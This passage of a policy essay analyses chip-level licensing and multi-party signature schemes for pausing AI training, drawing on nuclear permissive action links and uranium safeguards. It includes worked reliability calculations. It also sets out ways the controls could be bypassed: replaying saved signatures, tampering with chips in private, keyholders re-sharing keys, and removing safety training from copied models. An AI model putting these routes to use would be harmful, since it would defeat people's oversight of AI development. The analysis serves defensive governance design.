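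He acknowledges that the scheme has weaknesses and calls both it and liability rules "temporary stopgaps", because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. A pause would therefore help only if people used the time to build defenses, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Signers cannot use a common signature to single out one company, which protects a company that one of them dislikes but also protects a dangerous one. If one laboratory started a reckless training run, their only response would be to stop industrial AI everywhere, which they would surely hesitate to do. The scheme suits a worldwide emergency, and a law aimed at single systems, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would have to cover smaller emergencies.

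Using one signature for every device also creates a technical problem, because the signature cannot include a different random number from each chip. It could name the week instead, but then the chip would need a trustworthy clock. If the chip only rejected weeks it had already used, an owner could leave it off for ten weeks, save the published signatures, and use them to run the chip for the first ten weeks of a pause. Buterin does not explain how the hardware would keep track of time.

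### Are permissive action links a precedent?

A year before Buterin's post, Sastry and colleagues proposed that chips should start a job only when all designated parties had signed it. The signers might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, saying they "require multiple authorized individuals in order to unlock nuclear weapons for possible use".

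This is true of American practice as a whole but not of the lock, which opens for anyone who enters the right code. The requirement for several people comes from the two-person rule.

PALs show that a distant headquarters can control a weapon by withholding something the weapon needs to work. That is a good precedent for a chip that needs a license from one regulator, but it does little to support the idea that a device can make several parties agree.

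Two other nuclear systems are closer precedents. Minuteman equipment counts launch votes from separate crews, much as a chip would count signatures, although the crews all serve under one president. Launching the Thor missiles in Britain required action by officers of two governments, the kind of independence Sastry and colleagues want.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto can concentrate power as well as spread it. Requiring everyone's signature makes it harder for one developer to impose a risk on the world, but it also gives "enormous power" to each party that can refuse. They point to other fields in which well-meant vetoes have blocked progress, including progress toward the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve.

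The second warning is that signers have to know enough about a training run to judge it, but some of the details are trade secrets or personal data. The paper suggests carefully choosing what signers see, and perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a run will stay below a certain size without disclosing how the model works.

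This second problem seems more serious than the paper suggests. In Petrie's license check, the chip sends out a random number or an identification number, which gives the signer no information about the job the chip will run. The signer is like a missile crew that can tell whether an order is genuine but not whether it is wise. A guarantee processor can prove more, but it cannot show whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system wants to repair them or exploit them. A designer who wants signers to exercise judgment therefore has to give them auditors and a right to ask questions, or they will end up approving any request in the correct format.

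### The case against a switch in the chip

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, rejects the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had already summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips allowed hidden access, according to PC Gamer. Some American policymakers were asking at the time for controls that could disable chips remotely.

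Reber argued that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so someone who gained access to the switch and misused it could do great harm. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the US government would have kept spare keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's built-in access undermined users' trust.

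Supporters of licensing have a good answer to part of this. Reber was attacking controls that work without the owner's knowledge or consent. An offline license check could be public, and the guarantee processor's design would be open to inspection. A hacker would also have no "off" command to send, because the chip stops only when its allowance runs out. A stolen licensing key would let a thief run chips without permission, but it would not reveal the owner's data, whereas the Clipper Chip's spare keys would have let their holder read private messages. Most proposals also leave out consumer hardware, though data-center chips do serve hospitals.

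Nvidia's own record weakens its argument too. Petrie notes that the company restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. And a chip that starts only with firmware signed by Nvidia already depends on a key its owner does not control.

But licensing moves much of the danger from the chip to the signing keys, so there is still a single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Each backup, like a spare copy of a PAL code, is another thing to steal. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, but if all the signatures are necessary, permanently losing any one key would stop all the chips.

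Reber is also right that hardware mistakes are harder to correct than software mistakes. Petrie concedes that flawed security blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects ordinary chip testing to keep this risk low. Starting with firmware would let engineers find mistakes while they can still fix them, but firmware offers weaker protection against tampering.

The objection about trust is the hardest to answer. China questioned Nvidia over a suspected hidden control, and a foreign buyer would have much more reason to worry about a known control whose only key was in Washington. Shared signatures would help, since a buyer whose own government was one of the signers would have some protection. But a veto would not be enough, because with it that government could stop the chips but could not keep them running. The buyer would need either a rule that one refusal could not cut off its licenses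 or a baseline of computing that needs no license.

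## Choosing how many keys and how many signatures: a worked example

How often the chips stop, by accident or on purpose, depends on how many bodies hold keys and how many must sign. In this example, three bodies sign every week, as in Buterin's proposal, and the rule requires either all three signatures or any two. All probabilities and costs are assumptions, to be replaced with measured figures where they exist.

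### Stopping by accident

Let *m* be the probability that a body misses a given week for no good reason, perhaps because an official is ill or a computer has failed. Assume for now that each miss is independent of the others. Under three-of-three, the chips run all year only if the bodies produce 156 signatures without a miss, so the chance of at least one stoppage is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>156</sup>

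Under two-of-three, at least two bodies have to miss the same week, which has probability 3*m*² − 2*m*³. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is then

1 − (1 − 3*m*² + 2*m*³)<sup>52</sup>

If *m* is 0.1 percent, each body misses a week about once in 19 years. The yearly chance of a stoppage is 14.5 percent under three-of-three and 0.016 percent under two-of-three. If *m* is 1 percent, or about one miss every two years, those chances rise to 79 percent and 1.5 percent.

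Suppose the chips' owners will accept a 1 percent chance of an accidental stoppage each year. Under a two-of-three rule, each body can miss a week about once every two and a half years. Under a three-of-three rule, it can miss a week only once in about 300 years, and no institution could show in advance that it is that reliable.

Safety engineers and cryptographers have the same problem. When Lundteigen and Rausand calculate false stops in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, they treat a shutdown system that any one of *n* channels can trip as a chain of *n* links. In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) point out that one silent participant can block a three-of-three signature, and they warn against assuming that a higher threshold is simply safer.

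### Stopping on purpose

The same reasoning applies when bodies withhold their signatures deliberately. If each does so with probability *q*, the chips stop with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)³ under three-of-three and 3*q*² − 2*q*³ under two-of-three. Assume *q* is 50 percent in a real emergency and 2 percent in a false alarm.

| | Three-of-three | Two-of-three |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental stoppage within a year, *m* = 0.1% | 14.5% | 0.016% |
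| Accidental stoppage within a year, *m* = 1% | 79% | 1.5% |
| Chips stop in a real emergency | 87.5% | 50% |
| Chips stop in a false alarm | 5.9% | 0.12% |

The 2 percent applies to each false alarm, not to each week. If each body wrongly withheld its signature in 2 percent of weeks, a three-of-three rule would stop the chips about three times a year.

### When the bodies fail together

Now suppose that 30 percent of the time all three bodies respond to the same pressure by making the same choice, still withholding in half of real emergencies. Three-of-three then stops the chips in 0.7 × 87.5% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 76 percent, of real emergencies, and its false-alarm rate falls to 4.7 percent. Two-of-three still stops them in 50 percent of real emergencies, but its false-alarm rate rises almost sixfold, to 0.68 percent.

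This assumes the pressure in an emergency is equally likely to push either way. If it always pushed the bodies to sign, for instance because all three governments feared losing the same industry, a three-of-three rule would stop the chips only 61 percent of the time, and a two-of-three rule only 35 percent.

Accidental misses can have shared causes too. Engineers usually represent these with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures hit all the components at once. Engineers often estimate β from checklists. One in an international safety standard gives 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves, and an older one gives 30 percent when every factor is at its worst. These estimates rest on expert judgment about machinery, so they are only a rough guide to how often committee members would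 fail together.

With β at 10 percent and *m* at 1 percent, all three bodies miss together in 0.1 percent of weeks. That raises the yearly chance of a stoppage under two-of-three from 1.5 to 6.3 percent. With more reliable bodies, at *m* = 0.1 percent, the chance rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.016 to 0.53 percent, so most of the apparent safety of two-of-three came from assuming that the bodies miss independently.

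Changing the threshold does not help with these shared misses, because in this model they stop the chips under any rule. Designers have to remove what the bodies have in common, such as software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. If all three run the same signing program, one faulty update can stop them all from signing. Using different programs avoids this, though Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries dislike such diversity because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance errors.

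The beta-factor model pessimistically assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. Another model in the same work treats the shared cause as a shock that each component may survive. In one example, each component has a 20 percent chance of failing in a shock, so at least two of three fail 10.4 percent of the time. If a widespread internet outage were such a shock, it would stop the chips about 10 percent of the time if two of three signatures were required, and 49 percent of the time if all three were.

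### Five keys instead of three

A *k*-of-*n* rule stops the chips when *n* − *k* + 1 bodies withhold their signatures. Two refusals therefore stop the chips under both four-of-five and two-of-three, but four-of-five has five bodies that might refuse rather than three. The next table uses the shared-cause figures above, which are 30 percent for deliberate choices and a β of 10 percent for accidental misses.

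| | Three-of-three | Two-of-three | Four-of-five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental stoppage within a year, *m* = 0.1% | 13.6% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Accidental stoppage within a year, *m* = 1% | 77% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Chips stop in a real emergency | 76% | 50% | 72% |
| Chips stop in a false alarm | 4.7% | 0.68% | 0.87% |

A four-of-five rule stops the chips in nearly as many emergencies as a three-of-three rule and has far fewer accidents, but it needs five bodies that are truly separate. No single body has a veto, so a government that will join only if it can stop the chips alone will reject this rule.

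A designer could give that government a veto without giving one to everybody. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit schemes to the US standards agency NIST, including ones that don't rely on a simple count of signatures. For example, the chips might need signatures from one named body and either of two others. If the bodies are independent, this rule would stop the chips in 62.5 percent of real emergencies. But the yearly chance of an accidental stoppage would be 41 percent at *m* = 1 percent, almost entirely because no other body can stand in for the named one.

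### Stolen keys and changed thresholds

A thief who wants to run chips during a pause must steal as many keys as the rule requires signatures. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, a thief would get enough of them about once in 3,400 years under two-of-three and once in a million years under three-of-three. Three-of-three protects better against theft, but it lets a single keyholder who doesn't respond block authorization. Brandão and Peralta therefore require a separate threshold for each security property. Standards are still some way off, since NIST was still hearing preview talks in October 2026.

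When the bodies hold shares of a single key, they can replace the shares regularly without changing the public key in the chips. A thief then can't combine a share stolen before a replacement with one stolen after it. Under a two-of-three rule, the bodies can also recover from the permanent loss of one share.

This convenience is risky for anyone relying on the threshold. Brandão and colleagues note that holders can issue new shares for a different threshold and a different number of parties. A chip that stores only one public key cannot detect the change. Any group large enough to sign could also rebuild the whole key, so under two-of-three, two bodies could exclude the third. A chip that stores a separate public key for each body and counts the signatures prevents this, but nobody can replace a lost key without changing the chip.

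### Adding a grace period

A grace period lets the chips run for a set time after their permission lapses. With a one-week grace period, they stop only if too few signatures arrive two weeks in a row. If misses in different weeks are independent, the yearly chance of an accidental stoppage under three-of-three falls from 79 to 4.3 percent at *m* = 1 percent, and from 14.5 to 0.05 percent at *m* = 0.1 percent.

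Real outages can last longer than a week. If a tenth of the misses at *m* = 1 percent outlast the grace period, those alone raise the yearly chance of a stoppage back to 14.5 percent. So the designer needs to know how long outages last as well as how often they happen.

A grace period also delays a deliberate stop. Without one, chips keep running for up to seven days after the bodies decide to withhold, or three and a half on average. An extra week makes that seven to fourteen days, or ten and a half on average. The bodies could send a signed refusal that ends the grace period at once, but the chips' owner would have to deliver it and has an incentive not to. Slowing the chips automatically during the extra week would be more reliable. At a fifth of their normal speed, they would do 1.4 days' worth of work in that week.

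The bodies could instead sign every day and make each permission valid for a week. They could then make up a missed signature the next day, and the longest delay would still be seven days, though the average would rise to six and a half. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* similarly recommends permissions that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection or send licenses by satellite. But each body would have to sign 365 times a year, which makes careless signing more likely.

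### Weighing the two errors

Whether to require another signature depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) calculate the expected loss under every possible threshold and choose the threshold that minimizes it. They studied AI models that approve or reject proposals, but the method works for any voting body.

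Moving from two-of-three to three-of-three changes the outcome only when exactly two bodies would sign. With independent bodies, that happens in 37.5 percent of real emergencies and 5.8 percent of false alarms. The third signature is worth requiring if

emergencies per year × 37.5% × cost of missing one

is greater than

(false alarms per year × 5.8% + extra accidental stops per year) × cost of an unnecessary stop.

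This example assumes one real emergency every ten years, one false alarm a year, and that all unnecessary stops are equally harmful. Without a grace period, three-of-three adds about 0.16 accidental stops a year at *m* = 0.1 percent and 1.5 at *m* = 1 percent. The table shows how many times worse a missed emergency must be than an unnecessary stop for the stricter rule to be worthwhile.

| Choice | *m* = 0.1% | *m* = 1% |
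|---|---|---|
| Three-of-three over two-of-three | 5.7 | 42 |
| Four-of-five over two-of-three | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Three-of-three over four-of-five | 34 | 248 |

At *m* = 1 percent, four-of-five is the best of the three rules whenever a missed emergency does between 1.2 and 248 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Few designers could estimate that ratio precisely, but many could say whether it falls in a range this wide. People who expect AI to cause a global catastrophe may put the ratio far above 248, in which case they should prefer three-of-three. But they should count only the harm that a stop would prevent. If stopping the chips would avert the disaster one time in five, the disaster must do 1,240 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop for the ratio to reach 248.

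Adding the shared causes changes the right-hand column to 54, 1.4 and 317, a much smaller effect than the bodies' reliability has. Li and Hai also found that correlation mattered less than getting the costs right. With 174,384 votes from 28 language models, choosing thresholds by cost cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for correlated errors cut it only slightly further, to 50.77.

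### How the rule changes the signers

The calculation treats each body's willingness to refuse as fixed, but the rule itself may change it. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) explains that a member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the result undecided. The member's best policy therefore depends on the threshold. Under three-of-three, a body that refuses alone stops the chips and takes all the blame. If that led each body to refuse in fewer than 21 percent of real emergencies, three-of-three would stop the chips less often than two-of-three does with bodies that refuse half the time.

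A two-of-three rule may also discourage refusal, because a body that refuses alone angers the others and achieves nothing. Only rehearsals can show which effect is larger. The organizers could present the bodies with realistic warnings, some of them false, and record which bodies refuse under each rule.

The formulas also leave out bodies that withhold a signature to win a concession on something else. A single body can do this under three-of-three but needs a partner under two-of-three. If such disputes were common, they could cause more stoppages than illness and broken computers combined.

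The calculation also does not measure how strongly the signatures count as evidence of safety. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with one dissenter when members' errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones.

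## Where AI chips differ from nuclear weapons

A signature threshold is useful only if the chips enforce it and if stopping them prevents the harm. Nuclear states could assume both about their weapons more safely than AI chip designers can about their chips.

### Who holds the chip

American custodians guarded the weapons that permissive action links (PALs) locked, so the lock only had to hold until help came. The company or government that a chip lock has to restrain holds the chips itself and can tamper with them in private for years. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A chip lock must at least meet the hardest of Wiesner's four aims for a weapon lock, which was to make the weapon useless to whoever had seized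 it.

The owner's advantage is limited because each chip has its own lock. A thief has to defeat only one PAL to have a bomb, but training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If unlocking each chip took a day of skilled work, unlocking 10,000 would take forty technicians a working year. That would deter most companies, but a government could afford it, and a software flaw common to all the chips would make the work unnecessary.

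*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering mainly as a protection against states. Against weaker adversaries, it is enough that breaking the lock costs more than complying. Hardware that reveals tampering also requires unannounced inspections. Rehman points out that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment.

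States could also tamper with chips before anyone buys them. A weakness hidden during design, manufacturing or packaging would affect a whole production run. The United States had less reason to worry about this with PALs because it made its own. Governments that share control of chips would need to inspect the factories and cut open sample chips.

### Millions of chips in daily use

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 4,012 of them deployed (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips, or about 1,600 for every warhead. If locks wrongly disabled one chip in a thousand each year, 20,000 chips would stop working, most of them while doing paid work.

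But a chip scheme can tolerate some losses, because a few thousand missing chips would not be enough for the largest training runs, whereas a single missing warhead is a national emergency. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-center AI chips, so the rules could exempt phones and laptops.

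Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and more than six times Barnett's higher figure for a frontier training run, though the chips probably have many owners.

Shared authority over AI chips would need a register that follows each chip from the factory and location checks that don't depend on the owner's honesty. The Chip Security Act might allow much weaker checks, since Newsroom America lists company attestations among the permitted methods. Barnett would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing from large data centers instead. The register should start well before any limits do, because governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips secretly.

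### Models that anyone can copy

A bomb explodes once, and anyone who wants another has to build it, whereas a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Someone with a copy may also be able to remove its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

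Deleting the model would not reliably restore control. Developers spread copies over many chips during training and save more as they go, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that no copies remain.

Licensing still limits how widely someone can use a copied model. A few chips can run only a few copies, which might be enough to get instructions for making a pathogen. Running thousands of hacking agents or automating a research laboratory would take a large data center, which would need a license.

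Signers should therefore treat approval of a training run as approval of everything anyone might later do with the model. They could license the run in stages and test the model before each stage, though even an unfinished run would leave copies of the model. The developer would also need strong protection against theft. If a dangerous model existed anyway, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

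### The falling compute requirement

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the computing needed falls threefold each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher estimate on the models that needed the least computing to reach each level of capability.

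The table applies these rates to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today. It assumes the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Threefold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sixtyfold | 1,700 | 28 | Less than one |

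Running models is getting cheaper too, which makes copied models harder to contain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone cut it about threefold a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the best reason to doubt the steepest rows of the table. Its experiments suggest that most of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, people with few chips gain less from new methods, and a worldwide cap on the size of training runs would itself slow progress. But the result depends on extrapolating from small experiments across five orders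 of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a cap would not stop improvement of that kind.

Sastry and colleagues add that the most capable models will still need the most computing, so governments could continue to control them. This is less reassuring if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to design a pathogen, because models that need less computing will eventually reach that level too. In that case, chip licensing is only a stopgap, as Buterin said of his own scheme.

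Any size limit has to fall over time, so nobody should hardwire it into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test scores with less compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year, but if the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold a year, the limit would be ten times too high by the next review. A designer could schedule automatic reductions and let the panel correct them.

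### Recognizing a dangerous training run

A dangerous AI training run can look much like a safe one, whereas nobody would mistake a nuclear launch order for something harmless. Even the developer can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do. According to Sastry and colleagues, AI companies may let only a small group of their own employees see some of the details regulators want.

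The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it as the trigger because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. But a size limit can miss specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, therefore set the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models. Enforcing such a rule requires checking what data the developer is using.

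AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors in laboratories and data centers, where they could examine hardware and question staff. It compares hiding a banned training run from them to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is persuasive for a large run in a known data center, but inspectors would still have to decide whether an unusual run was dangerous.

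Nuclear inspectors protect secrets with "information barriers", which reveal just enough about a warhead to show whether it complies with an agreement. These work because the parties have agreed what to look for. AI signers would need a similar agreement before the first request, covering at least the size of the training run, the type of data and the tests the model must pass. Inspectors could then see the trade secrets and give the signers only their findings. If the evidence was unclear, the signers should refuse the request, since a new run can usually wait.

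### Who can set the terms

The United States could decide how to lock its nuclear bombs in Europe because it had made them and still owned them. No government is in that position with its rivals' AI systems. A global scheme would need the United States and China to accept locks on their own chips.

Chip production gives some countries leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the specialized memory. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 66 percent of the AI computing power in use. If these companies' home governments agreed, they could require a lock on almost every advanced chip made outside China. Buyers who want to stay at the frontier need new chips every few years, so the sellers could also renew or tighten their terms.

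China's own production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's until at least 2030. But 880,000 is almost nine times Barnett's higher figure for training a frontier model. Withholding chips can keep China behind, but it probably can't prevent a dangerous training run there. Pressure also gives buyers a reason to develop their own supply, which would gradually reduce the sellers' leverage.

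The suppliers also have some leverage over the United States. The Dutch government could in principle block exports of the chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could block exports of the chips. This leverage resembles a NATO host's veto over stationing, because it covers only new chips, not those already installed.

Arms control is the best nuclear precedent for agreement between rivals. In the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, but neither gave the other a key to its missiles. An AI scheme could begin the same way, with each government locking its own chips and letting the other inspect them. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare for such verification.

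In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and would use chip controls mainly against terrorists and small rogue states. Their plan needs no shared keys. But a government would have to recognize a dangerous project inside a rival's data centers, and attacking the wrong one could start a war.

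### Chips as uranium

In addition to citing permissive action links, Sastry and colleagues compare computing to uranium. Enrichment plants can turn mined uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as developers can use manufactured chips to train harmless or dangerous models. Both enrichment and training need expensive equipment that outsiders can monitor. They concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, which makes a data center the equivalent of an enrichment plant.

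In terms of possession and daily use, AI chips are much more like the nuclear material inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency than like a weapon with a nuclear lock. The agency inspects material that countries own and use every day for peaceful purposes. It relies on records, seals and visits, and tries to detect cheating early enough for others to respond. Chips have the advantage of being easier to control at the source, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

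Chips are also harder to track than uranium because they give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Copied models have no good nuclear equivalent. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, but someone with a model's file can skip the expensive training.

Inspectors can report a suspicious enrichment plant, but they cannot stop it. A designer who wants a training run to need several parties' consent therefore has to borrow that feature from nuclear use control. The designer can also use accounting like that for uranium to find chips that are being used without anyone asking for consent.

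The uranium comparison also supplies a useful measure, breakout time, which is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. For chips, it would be how long an owner needs to train a dangerous model after defeating the locks. If training takes ninety days, monthly inspections leave time to respond. But if the compute required falls tenfold in a year, the same chips could then do it in nine days, and the owner could complete the whole run between two inspections.
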